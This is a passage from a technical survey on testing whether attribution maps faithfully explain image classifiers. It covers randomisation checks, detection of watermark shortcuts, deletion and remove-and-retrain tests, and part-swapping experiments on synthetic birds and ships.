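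After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of a network, the Integrated Gradients map for a photograph of a junco, a small songbird, still showed the bird. The ranking of the pixels by absolute score also stayed similar, but when the scores kept their plus and minus signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. They traced the bird's visibility to the method's formula, which multiplies the gradients by the pixel values, so the picture's structure remains in the map even if the gradients are noise.

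Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, had objected to an earlier version of this result. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives every black pixel a score of zero, and nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical picture of a handwritten digit are black, so any two networks agree on most of the map. On the remaining pixels, the rank correlation of the absolute scores fell to about 0.4, the same as when a digit is multiplied by each of two lists of random numbers and the results are compared. Sundararajan and Taly claimed only that the check hadn't shown the maps to be untrustworthy. Their reply defends the signed scores well, but it doesn't help someone who looks at a map of absolute values, because the digit shows up in that map for either network.

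The result also depends on the choice of pictures. If a photograph contains one centred object, even a random network may respond mostly to that object, and the correct map for a trained network would highlight it too. Similar maps are then little evidence about the method. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, each picture combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The guided backpropagation maps for the trained network highlighted the espresso, while those for a random network highlighted both. They judged this from example maps and gave no similarity scores, but the examples do show that guided backpropagation maps depend on the model. They concluded that the check may be too weak a basis for choosing between methods.

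Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, questioned how researchers compare the maps. (Several of them had helped develop LRP, which does poorly in the check.) A common measure is the structural similarity index, or SSIM, which compares maps $A$ and $B$ patch by patch:

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{k_1 + 2\,m_A m_B}{k_1 + m_A^2 + m_B^2}\cdot\frac{k_2 + 2\,c_{AB}}{k_2 + v_A + v_B}$$

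Here $m$ is the average score in a patch, $v$ is the variance, $c_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are constants. Identical maps get a value of 1. Two maps of unrelated noise have zero covariance, so they get a value near 0 if their variance is large compared with $k_2$. A noisy method can therefore look very sensitive to the weights without being informative.

Binder and colleagues also argued that randomising the upper layers shouldn't completely change a faithful map, because it leaves the lower layers as they were. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, so the lake should stay dark in the map. Strong responses also tend to persist. By their theorem, if the activations in one region are at least five times those in another region of the same size, random weights have at most about a 6% chance of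 giving the weaker region the larger contribution to a unit's output. In occlusion tests on trained networks, guided backpropagation and LRP did better than the gradient, which had beaten them in the randomisation check.

They still accept the randomisation check as a pass-or-fail test, which seems to be its best use. Even then, the result can depend on how the similarity between maps is measured. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tests a vision transformer with built-in explanations. After all the weights were randomised, one kind of map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 to the original, which suggests almost no change, but the top tenth of patches in the two maps overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance.

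A random network is also a poor control for detecting a shortcut. An attribution method could pass a check against a random network and still highlight the watermark for every trained network, including those that ignore it. The right control is a trained network that classifies accurately without using the watermark.

### Models with a shortcut and normal models

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* made this comparison with three tasks: estimating a child's age group from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and telling ten dog breeds apart. The researchers planted one of three signals in the training pictures of a single class: a hospital tag, vertical stripes, or a blurred background. In the hand X-ray task, that class was "pre-puberty".

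They then measured how much each model relied on the signal, before making any maps. They took pictures that lacked the signal and that the model did not assign to the chosen class, then added the signal. The spurious score is the proportion of these pictures that the model then assigned to that class. They called a model "spurious" if its score was above 0.85, and "normal" if its score was below 0.1 for every class and all three signals.

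Three measures compare the resulting maps, using SSIM:

- The known-signal measure compares the spurious model's map of a tagged picture with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A high value is good.
- The unknown-signal measure compares the two models' maps of a picture without the tag. A high value means that a user who has no tagged pictures would see nothing unusual.
- The false-alarm measure compares the two models' maps of a tagged picture. A high value means that the normal model would arouse the same suspicion as the spurious one. A variant compares the normal model's map with the ideal map.

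The table gives the results for the tag. Each cell shows the range for the input gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, followed by the value for guided backpropagation.

| Measure | Bone age | Knee | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.65–0.67; 0.81 | 0.47–0.51; 0.76 | 0.71–0.79; 0.88 |
| Unknown signal | 0.35–0.39; 0.75 | 0.32–0.35; 0.66 | 0.39–0.42; 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51–0.55; 0.68 | 0.45–0.47; 0.69 | 0.59–0.68; 0.73 |
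| False alarm, against the ideal map | 0.46–0.56; 0.61 | 0.41–0.48; 0.63 | 0.73–0.77; 0.81 |

When the researchers knew about the tag and used pictures that contained it, the maps of both spurious and normal models highlighted it. On the dog pictures, the input gradient's map matched the tag-only map slightly better for the normal model (0.76) than for the spurious one (0.71). On bone age, the Integrated Gradients map matched better for the spurious model (0.67) than for the normal one (0.46). The background blur was harder to find, with the known-signal measure between 0.13 and 0.35 for all methods and tasks.

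The paper also concludes that the maps don't reveal a tag or stripe when the user has no pictures that contain it, but its SSIM scores don't support this very well. The conclusion requires the two models' maps of ordinary pictures to be similar. Three of the four methods scored between 0.32 and 0.42, and by the paper's own rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity. Taken at face value, these scores mean the maps looked quite different. Only guided backpropagation produced similar maps, and it tends to do that for any two models.

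Low similarity doesn't show that the methods work, either, because gradient maps are noisy and noise alone can lower SSIM. Interpreting the score requires a comparison between two normal models trained from different random starting weights. If those also score about 0.37 against each other, the shortcut has had no measurable effect on the maps of ordinary pictures, whereas a score of 0.9 would mean it has changed them a great deal. The researchers trained five models of each kind, so they could have made this comparison, but they don't report it. Even a large difference might not help in practice, because a user normally has only one model and would have to notice from its maps alone that something was wrong. The paper also examined this with 200 participants.

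### Training a classifier to read the maps

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) replaced the similarity measure with a second classifier, which predicts from an attribution map whether the model being explained relies on a shortcut. The explainer divergence score is this classifier's accuracy. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, which gives the score a clear baseline that SSIM lacks.

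For each planted signal, Cardozo and colleagues trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the second classifier on Integrated Gradients maps from 70 models of each kind and tested it on maps from the other 30 of each. The images came from dSprites and 3dshapes, two artificial collections of simple shapes. The signals were a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, and faint noise over the whole image.

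| Signal | dSprites, all pictures | dSprites, other classes without the signal | 3dshapes, all pictures | 3dshapes, other classes without the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The surprising results are in the columns for other classes, where the pictures contained no signal and their classes never had one in training. On 3dshapes, the second classifier could still almost always identify the models with the shortcut, though people could see no obvious sign of it in the maps. So learning a shortcut can change a model's maps even for pictures unrelated to it.

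This partly answers the 2022 finding that maps are ineffective for unknown shortcuts, since it shows that maps can contain information about the shortcut. But the second classifier had learned from 70 models with exactly the same shortcut, which nobody could provide if the shortcut were unknown. It may also have picked up some other by-product of training on altered pictures. The results for 3dshapes, which uses clean, computer-generated shapes, may not carry over to photographs.

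Cardozo and colleagues also tested the older measures on maps of pure noise. The maps scored 0.97 on the known-signal measure and almost 1.00 on the other two, while the second classifier correctly scored 0.51. *Post hoc Explanations*, by contrast, reports an SSIM below 0.001 for two random images. The SSIM formula allows both results because, with zero covariance, its second factor becomes $k_2/(k_2+v_A+v_B)$, which is near 0 for strong noise and near 1 for faint noise. An SSIM value is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline computed on the same scale.

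### Cats, dogs and a watermark

Clark and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on three versions of a collection of 4,800 cat photographs and 4,800 dog photographs. In the first version, 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs had a translucent white watermark near the top. In the second, half of each class had the watermark. The third had no watermarks. For each version, they used five random splits of the data and five sets of starting weights.

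The table gives the AUC for each combination of training and test pictures.

| Trained with the watermark | Tested: tied to the class | Tested: balanced | Tested: absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied to the class | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Absent | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The first row shows an ordinary shortcut. The networks scored highest, at 0.92, when the watermark predicted the class, and dropped to 0.79 when it didn't. The networks trained on balanced pictures did equally well in every test.

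Clark and colleagues then gave all the networks the same test pictures, once with the watermark and once without. They considered five hypotheses about when a map would highlight it:

- **Informativeness:** mostly for networks trained with the watermark tied to the class.
- **Suppression:** also for networks trained on balanced pictures, which may use the watermark to cancel its own effect on the animal behind it.
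- **Novelty:** only for networks that had never seen a watermark.
- **Salience:** for every network, whenever the watermark is in the picture, because it stands out.
- **None of these, or several at once.**

For a map with absolute scores $a_i$, a picture of $D$ pixels and a watermark $W$ of $|W|$ pixels, they computed the relative importance

$$\text{RIW} = \frac{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i\in W} a_i}{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} a_i}$$

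The experiment covered five methods. Deconvolution is closely related to guided backpropagation, and Gradient SHAP estimates Shapley values from gradients. LRP-ε is the basic LRP rule with a small stabilising term, while LRP-αβ passes positive and negative contributions down separately. The table shows the average relative importance of watermark pixels in watermarked pictures. A value of 2 means that a watermark pixel gets twice the average score.

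| Method | Watermark tied to the class | Balanced | Absent in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| LRP-ε | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |

In the same pictures without the watermark, the area where it had been scored between 1.0 and 1.2 for every method and every kind of training. So the watermark raised attribution regardless of what the network had learned, and attribution to it was highest in networks trained without watermarks.

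Clark and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in relative importance each factor explained. The presence of a watermark in the picture explained between 45% and 67%, depending on the method, while whether the network had trained on tied or balanced watermarks explained only 2% to 3%.

The second figure understates the effect of training. The calculation includes the pictures without a watermark, where no one would expect a difference, and the large jump between marked and unmarked pictures increases the total variation. The published averages and standard errors imply that training explains roughly 9% to 19% of the variation among watermarked pictures alone, with LRP-αβ at the top of that range. That is still too little for a reader to tell from one map whether the network has the shortcut. For example, a relative importance of 1.8 from Integrated Gradients is almost no evidence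 of which kind of network produced it.

### Edges, brightness and inverted colours

If the maps depend so little on training, a filter that doesn't use the network at all should produce similar ones. Clark and colleagues tried a Laplace filter, which subtracts four times a pixel's value from the sum of its four neighbours, so it responds to edges. It gave the watermark an average relative importance of 1.7, the same as most attribution methods gave for the balanced networks. Even the raw pixel values, used as a map, gave 1.4.

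The watermark was bright and had sharp edges, so either property could have drawn the attribution. To separate the two, Clark and colleagues inverted the colour encoding, so that 0 stood for the brightest pixels and 1 for the darkest. This changed the numbers the network received but not how the photograph looked on a screen. New networks trained on these numbers were as accurate as the earlier ones, and the absolute values of the Laplace filter's output stayed the same.

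For Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, the result reversed, and the watermarked area got a lower share of the attribution with the watermark than without it. Integrated Gradients showed the same reversal, except in networks trained without watermarks, where there was no visible change. Only deconvolution and LRP-αβ still highlighted the watermark, as the edge filter did.

The reversal occurs for Integrated Gradients because the method multiplies by the distance from the baseline, which is zero by default. Zero means black in the usual encoding and white in the inverted one, so a white watermark is far from the baseline in the first case and close to it in the second. "Salience" is a somewhat misleading name for what drives these methods, since the watermark stands out equally to a viewer in both encodings.

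The second study used brightness as the shortcut, which has no location in the image. Clark and colleagues collected 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles and separated each into hue, lightness and saturation. In the tied version, they darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures. In the balanced version, they darkened a quarter and brightened a quarter of each class. The shortcut had a much stronger effect than in the first study. The AUC of networks trained on the tied version fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on balanced pictures.

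The share of attribution on the lightness channel depended mainly on the test picture. For every method except deconvolution, it was higher in brightened pictures and lower in darkened ones, regardless of how the network had been trained. As one would want, deconvolution gave lightness extra attribution in both darkened and brightened pictures, but only for networks that had learned lightness as a shortcut. However, it also highlighted the watermark regardless of training, so this one good result is only weak evidence that it is reliable.

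### How far the watermark result reaches

Clark and colleagues conclude that the low-level properties of a picture dominate the maps, largely independently of the model. Their data support this for the comparison between tied and balanced training. The networks that had never seen a watermark are a less clean control, because their AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the pictures had watermarks, and to 0.85 when most of the watermarks were on dogs. The watermark must have changed these networks' scores, and apparently pushed them towards "cat". If so, the networks relied on it in the sense relevant to faithfulness, and a map that highlighted it was partly correct.

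This is less of a problem for the balanced networks, since their AUC hardly changed. But they may have used the watermark as a suppressor, in which case a faithful map should highlight it too. Clark and colleagues don't report how much each network's score changed when they added the watermark to a picture. A measurement like the spurious score would have shown how many of these highlights were false alarms.

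Using absolute values is a more serious limitation. Suppose a watermark has four pixels with scores of +3, −3, +2 and −2. The network reacts to each pixel, but the scores sum to 0, so the watermark as a whole adds nothing. In a network with the shortcut, the scores might be +3, +3, +2 and +2, which sum to 10. The absolute scores sum to 10 in both networks, so taking absolute values would hide the difference the experiment was meant to detect.

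Using signed rather than absolute attribution scores may change the result. Hinns and Martens averaged signed scores, and the watermark ranked near the bottom for a network trained without watermarks. In Clark and colleagues' cat and dog experiment, the watermark received the most attribution for such networks. The two studies also differ in other ways, and nobody has yet repeated the cat and dog experiment with signed totals. Clark and colleagues' result still applies to the many published maps that show absolute values.

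Clark and colleagues also deliberately kept every method at its default settings. The defaults often follow the recommendations of the methods' developers, and the LRP-αβ settings match those used in the study of the horse tag. LRP-αβ also separated tied from balanced training most clearly, with 2.0 against 1.7. Better settings might therefore widen the gap, but tuning a method until it finds the watermark requires knowing about the watermark.

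The networks had only three convolutional layers and were trained from scratch on 6,720 pictures. A larger network might give different maps. In the 2022 experiments, which included the much deeper ResNet-50, maps also highlighted a tag the model ignored, so the effect is less likely to be limited to small networks. Those experiments also covered the input gradient and SmoothGrad, which Clark and colleagues left out. Neither study included Grad-CAM, LIME or occlusion. Grad-CAM is the most important omission because so many papers rely on it. It passed the randomisation checks and did comparatively well with the pasted dogs of Yang and Kim, but those results can't replace a comparison of its maps for networks with and without the same shortcut.

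### A bright sail against a dark sea

Like the white watermark, a white sail is bright and has sharp edges, which give it the same advantages in an attribution map. Suppose a sail pixel has the value 0.9 and a sea pixel 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the network's average gradient is the same for both, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives the sail pixel nine times the score. If the average gradient is 1 for the sail and 4 for the sea, the scores are 0.9 and 0.4, so the map still highlights the sail. A classifier that depends mainly on dark water could therefore produce a map that seems to show it has learned sails.

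An easy way to check for the effect of brightness is to repeat the map with a white baseline. The sail is then 0.1 from the baseline and the sea is 0.9 from it, so if the map still highlights the sail, brightness can't be the reason. Methods that have no baseline can be tested with photographs of dark sails against bright water. Neither test removes the effect of sharp edges, which would favour the sail in any of these pictures.

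One can compare the sailboat classifier with a second network that has the same design and is trained on the same photographs, but learns a label that sails don't predict, such as whether the sky is cloudy. Before making any maps, one would replace the sails with background to confirm that the second network's answers hardly change. If its map for "cloudy" highlights the sail anyway, the same highlight in the sailboat classifier's map is poor evidence that the classifier relies on sails.

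## Experiments that remove or replace parts of the picture

One way to measure how much a classifier relies on the sail is to remove the sail from the photograph and see how far the "sailboat" score falls. But something has to fill the gap, and the classifier also responds to the filling.

### Deleting the highlighted pixels

The most common check of this kind is the deletion test. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) describes a version in which the experimenter removes pixels in order of attribution, highest first, and records how quickly the predicted probability falls. Each step removes 1% of the pixels, or 502 pixels in a 224 × 224 picture. The insertion test starts from a blurred picture and puts the pixels back in the same order.

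*Learn to Rank* (2026) summarises each curve by the area under it. If $x^{(k)}$ is the picture after $k$ of $n$ steps, the deletion score is roughly

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} P_c\big(x^{(k)}\big)$$

A lower score is better. If the probability stays near 1 until a tenth of the pixels are removed and then drops to 0, the map scores about 0.1. If the same drop comes only after half of the pixels are removed, the map scores about 0.5.

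*Learn to Rank* trains a network to produce maps that do well on the two tests. This is risky: *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which optimising the removal order for the largest change in prediction made it a worse description of the model's behaviour.

A drop in the class score is also weak evidence without a control. *endoExplain* (2026) tested Grad-CAM and four related methods on a classifier of colonoscopy pictures. In the 172 pictures with high scores, deleting the highlighted regions lowered the class score by between 0.52 and 1.69 on average, depending on the method. Deleting random regions lowered it by 1.91, more than any of the five methods did. Across all 1,000 pictures, deleting the highlighted regions raised the score on average for four of the five methods. One of those four, Eigen-CAM,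 had the best overlap with the lesions that doctors had marked.

### Blank patches are unlike anything in training

Random deletions can do that much damage because photographs with holes in them are unlike the whole photographs the network was trained on. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small square patches of ImageNet photographs and gave the results to a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. When half of the patches were missing at random, its predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "carton" and "crossword puzzle", which a grid of black squares somewhat resembles.

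Jain and colleagues found that the classifier's predictions changed quickly even when they blacked out the least relevant patches first. Once a quarter of the picture was black, most of the new predictions had little to do with the original class. They call this distortion missingness bias.

The choice of fill colour affects attribution methods that blank out patches themselves, such as LIME. LIME maps made with eight different fill colours agreed on the top patches barely more than random maps did. A deletion test on a ResNet then compared four kinds of map: the ResNet's own, one from a second network of the same design, one from a network of a different design, and a random one. Deleting patches according to each map changed the ResNet's answers at about the same rate, so the test couldn't distinguish LIME from a random map.

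Vision transformers can avoid this problem because an experimenter can leave patches out instead of painting them black. Jain and colleagues tested a transformer this way. It kept its original prediction much longer, and when the prediction did change, the new one was usually related to the old. In the deletion test, the transformer's own LIME maps now did better than the other three kinds.

The problem returns when people paint black patches for a transformer after all, which they still do. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, give the example of a transformer that detects tumours in brain scans. Blacking out irrelevant patches changed its answer from "tumor" to "healthy", although the tumour was still in plain view. To measure the bias, they compare how often the model gives each answer on intact pictures ($p_c$) and on pictures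 with random patches missing ($q_c$):

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_c q_c \ln\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

Suppose the model labels half of the intact scans "tumor" but only a tenth of the masked ones. The bias is then $0.1\ln 0.2 + 0.9\ln 1.8 \approx 0.37$, where 0 means no shift. The measure compares only totals, so it would also be 0 if masking changed equal numbers of labels from "tumor" to "healthy" and from "healthy" to "tumor".

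Their remedy passes the classifier's class scores $z$ through a simple correction, $Wz + b$, without retraining the classifier. They fit $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected answer for a masked picture matches the original answer for the intact one. On the brain scans, LIME and SHAP were then better at finding patches sufficient to maintain the model's confidence. But the target for the correction stays "tumor" even when the black patches happen to cover the tumor, so the correction may also hide some of the real effect of removing evidence.

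### When either feature is enough

Removing features one at a time would miss some kinds of reliance, even if each feature could be removed perfectly. Suppose a classifier's score is max(sail, water), where each feature is 1 when present and 0 when absent. If both are present, removing either one leaves the score at 1, although removing both drops it to 0.

To catch this, one has to remove the features together as well as separately. Let $g_{ab}$ be the score, where $a = 1$ if the sail is missing and $b = 1$ if the water is missing. The interaction between the two is

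$$I = g_{00} - g_{10} - g_{01} + g_{11}$$

For the either-or classifier, the interaction is $1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$. For a classifier that needs both features, it is $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$. If each feature contributes half of the score, it is $1 - \tfrac12 - \tfrac12 + 0 = 0$, and removing one feature at a time gives the right answer. The number of versions of each picture needed for a complete test doubles with each added part, so six parts take 64 versions and 20 parts take over a million.

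### Removing pixels and retraining

Photographs contain an enormous amount of redundant information, as Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, found when they tried to separate the loss of information from the shock of an altered picture. Their test, remove-and-retrain or ROAR, works as follows:

1. Train a network and make an attribution map for every training and test picture.
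2. In each picture, replace the pixels with the highest scores, say the top 50%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training pictures and measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures.
4. Compare this with the accuracy after removing the same number of pixels at random.

Because the new network was trained on images with grey pixels, those pixels should no longer cause errors just by being unfamiliar. If the map is good, greying out the pixels it marks as important should remove the useful information and leave the new network with low accuracy.

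On ImageNet, the original network classified 76.7% of the intact pictures correctly. After the researchers removed 90% of the pixels at random, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a network trained on such pictures reached 63.5%. So most of the drop occurred because the original network had not been trained on such pictures, and a tenth of the pixels is nearly enough to recognise what is in a photograph.

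Hooker and colleagues tested 18 ways of ranking pixels on three photo collections. Removing the pixels that the input gradient, Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation ranked highest reduced accuracy less than removing random pixels, at every level from 10% to 90% of pixels removed. A plain edge filter did at least as well as these methods. Only two families of methods clearly beat random removal. SmoothGrad-Squared averages squared gradients over noisy copies of the picture, and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients over such copies.

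This result doesn't prove that the popular maps are worthless, because they describe the original network and not the new one. Suppose the original network relied on sails and its maps correctly highlighted them. With the sails gone from the training pictures, the new network could learn to use the water, and its accuracy would hardly fall. A faithful map would then score badly on ROAR. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the two networks differ and that accuracy may not fall until the last of several redundant features has gone. Their argument that a large drop is still good evidence for a map seems right, but the lack of a drop is much harder to interpret.

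The arrangement of the removed pixels can also reveal the class. If a map marks exactly the pixels of a sail, the edited picture contains a sail-shaped patch of grey, and the new network can learn to recognise that shape. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) showed that the shape of the mask alone can reveal the class and strongly distort the score. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reported that the blurriness of a map also biases the test. One plausible reason is that a map with scattered bright pixels removes single points whose neighbours have almost the same colour, whereas a smooth map removes solid blocks. Consistent with this, the two families that did well in ROAR tended to remove whole objects.

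Cai and colleagues identified another problem, caused by negative scores. Suppose sails are stronger evidence for "windsurfer" than for "sailboat". In photographs of windsurfers, the sail has a high positive score, so the experimenter removes it. In photographs of sailboats, it may have a negative score, so the experimenter leaves it in. After the edit, only the sailboats still have sails, so the new network can use the sail to recognise them more easily than before.

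They therefore reversed the test, keeping the highest-scoring pixels and removing the rest. They also tried retraining only the last layer, to stay closer to the original model. On three small image datasets, Integrated Gradients now beat random selection, the input gradient and SmoothGrad. On ImageNet, its maps did no better than random ones for Swin-T, a type of vision transformer.

Cai and colleagues justify the new test partly on the grounds that it ranks Integrated Gradients first, as they think theory predicts. That is circular if the aim is to find out whether Integrated Gradients works. The Swin-T result partly answers this objection, because it shows that the test does not always favor Integrated Gradients. Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping the top pixels, and found that the methods then scored so similarly that the test gave little indication of which was better.

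Shah and colleagues compared the two ends of the ranking directly. Their version, DiffROAR, trains one network on pictures that contain only the top $k$ percent of pixels and another on pictures that contain only the bottom $k$ percent:

$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{accuracy}(\text{top } k) - \text{accuracy}(\text{bottom } k)$$

A random ranking gets 0 on average. For the input gradients of ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the result was negative whenever $k$ was below 40%, meaning that the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful to a new network than those with the largest. The result was positive for small, simple networks on photographs of house numbers, but no better than random on pictures of clothing. Adversarially trained networks got positive results on all four datasets.

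These tests still train new networks, so they measure how much class information the pixels contain and only indirectly how the original network used it. Shah and colleagues made the same point about missing ground truth, so they built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which the informative block is known.

### Taking whole parts off synthetic birds

An experimenter can remove a part from a computer-generated picture without leaving a hole. *FunnyBirds* (2023) introduced 50,500 pictures of 50 invented bird species, each assembled from a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail. The software can render the same bird in the same scene without its tail. Every complete bird has all five parts, so removing one never turns a bird into another species.

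The benchmark turns an attribution map into five numbers by adding up the scores on each part. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the checks that follow. One removes each part in turn, records the drop in the class score, and asks whether the map ranks the parts in the same order. With $d_p$ for the difference between a part's two ranks, the rank correlation over $n$ parts is

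$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_p d_p^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

If the map ranks the beak first and the wings second, but the model reacts most to the wings and then to the beak, and the other three ranks match, the correlation is $1 - 12/120 = 0.9$.

Removing one part at a time fails as a check when the model can recognise a bird by either its beak or its tail, because removing only one of them has no effect. Another check helps by taking sets of parts known to be enough to identify the species and measuring how fully the map covers one of these sets. A third looks at parts whose removal changes the model's score by less than 5%, which the map should not highlight. *ConEx* (2026) lists completeness, correctness and contrastivity as the three aspects that make up the overall score.

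A good result on removing parts of a picture need not carry over to other edits. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) tested its methods on FunnyBirds both by removing parts and by painting them over or changing their texture, and treats these as separate questions. Similarly, a classifier may handle a missing sail well but fail when the sail has an unusual pattern.

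### Changing the background

In real photographs, an experimenter can fill the removed region with part of another photograph. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), which tests attribution maps for detectors of edited pictures, replaces a suspicious region with the same region of the unedited original. The result looks like an ordinary photograph, unlike a picture with a grey hole.

In *Noise or Signal* (2021), Xiao and colleagues tested the effect of backgrounds by cutting objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasting them onto other backgrounds. Networks of the time made more errors when the new background came from a different class than when it came from the same one. Clumsy editing can't explain the difference, because both kinds of picture had been cut and pasted.

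Beery and colleagues, in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), used unedited pictures from automatic wildlife cameras. Each camera stays in one place, so its background hardly changes. Classifiers trained on some cameras did well on new pictures from those cameras but much worse on pictures from others. This tests generalisation under a distribution shift more than reliance on the background. Moving to a new camera changes the vegetation, the light, the viewing angle and the mix of animals, and the drop in accuracy doesn't show which change caused it.

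Both studies used networks that are now old, so they show that classifiers can depend on the background but not how much current ones do.

### Swapping the parts of ships

Mohammad and Younis (2026) ran the most thorough replacement experiment, reported in *HullProbe*, to find out which parts of a ship a classifier uses to identify its type. Ship types differ mostly in the superstructure, meaning everything above the hull, such as the cranes of a bulk carrier, the stacked containers of a container ship, and the pipes on a tanker's deck. The hulls look broadly similar. A classifier that relied on the hull could still do well in testing and then fail when something hid the superstructure.

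HullProbe divides every ship into six parts. A segmentation network fine-tuned on 1,014 hand-marked ships separates hull from superstructure, and the software then cuts the ship into three equal lengths. To swap a part, the software takes the same part from a second ship, the donor, stretches it to fit, and pastes it into the exact outline of the original part. The water, the sky and the ship's size don't change.

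Each part can come from the original or the donor, so there are $2^6 = 64$ versions of the ship, and HullProbe tests all of them. Write $z$ for the list of swapped parts, $z \oplus e_p$ for the same list with part $p$ switched, and $F_d(z)$ for whether the classifier still names the original type with donor $d$. The influence of a part is the probability that switching it makes a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right:

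$$\text{Inf}_p = \Pr_{d,z}\big[F_d(z) \neq F_d(z \oplus e_p)\big]$$

Because the other five parts vary too, this measure can pick up a part whose role shows only when another part is missing.

Pasting a part into an image leaves seams, which can change the classifier's answer on their own. As a control, HullProbe repeats every swap with a donor of the same type. For example, a container ship with another container ship's hull has the same kind of seams but is still a container ship. HullProbe subtracts the influence in these same-type swaps from the influence in different-type swaps to estimate how much the classifier responds to the type of the part. The hull-share is the fraction of the corrected total that comes from the three hull parts.

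The table shows the results for 277 ships from MARVEL, a collection with 26 types of vessel. The classifier, a modern convolutional network called ConvNeXt-Tiny, had a test accuracy of 77.6%.

| Part | Influence, donor of another type | Influence, donor of the same type | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hull, forward | 0.137 | 0.092 | 0.045 |
| Hull, middle | 0.211 | 0.139 | 0.072 |
| Hull, aft | 0.138 | 0.090 | 0.048 |
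| Superstructure, forward | 0.150 | 0.107 | 0.043 |
| Superstructure, middle | 0.284 | 0.177 | 0.107 |
| Superstructure, aft | 0.153 | 0.113 | 0.040 |

The differences for the hull add up to 0.165 out of a total of 0.355, a hull-share of 46% (95% interval 41% to 52%). With the control, average influence fell from 0.18 to 0.06, so about two thirds of a part's apparent importance was a reaction to seams and ordinary variation between ships of the same type. Deletion tests rarely have a comparable control, and there is no reason to think that black patches disturb a classifier less.

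Single parts accounted for 63% of the variation across the 64 versions, and interactions between pairs of parts accounted for another 17%. Changing one part at a time would therefore have given a reasonable but incomplete account of this classifier's behavior.

#### Checking the measure on planted shortcuts

Mohammad and Younis also planted shortcuts, to compare the measure with a known reliance on them. They gave each ship in two groups one of two fixed hulls, and the hull matched the label 90% of the time in training. They then trained networks in five ways, from ordinary training to methods that use knowledge of the shortcut to remove it. They used three pairs of hulls and three random starts for each method, for a total of 45 networks.

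Networks trained the ordinary way had an average worst-group accuracy of 20%, and swapping the hull changed 56% of their answers. With the most effective method, which retrains the last layer on balanced groups, worst-group accuracy was 65% and the swap changed 12% of answers. Across all 45 networks, the correlation between worst-group accuracy and the share of answers changed by the swap was −0.94.

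Part of that agreement follows from the design. The worst group consists of ships whose hull suggests the wrong label, and giving a correctly labelled ship the other hull creates the same kind of picture, so a network that fails on one tends to fail on the other. Mohammad and Younis therefore tried a hull from a type of ship that the networks had never seen. Swapping in this hull changed 23% of the answers after ordinary training and 12% after the most effective method. The difference is smaller, but it shows that the measure does more than detect memorised hulls.

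They also tested how much the segmentation network affected the result. On 194 ships with hand-marked boundaries, replacing the network's boundaries with the hand-marked ones changed the hull-share by only about 0.01.

#### What the attribution maps missed

In a separate test the researchers tinted the hulls red or blue, and the colour again usually matched the label. They measured the networks' reliance on the tint by changing it and counting how many answers changed. They also made attribution maps for the same networks and calculated the share of attribution on the hull, which covered about 12% of the picture.

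| Training method | Worst-group accuracy | Answers changed by recolouring | Grad-CAM share | Integrated Gradients share | RISE share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Groups of equal size | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Extra weight on early errors | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Extra weight on the worst group | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
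| Last layer retrained on balanced groups | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

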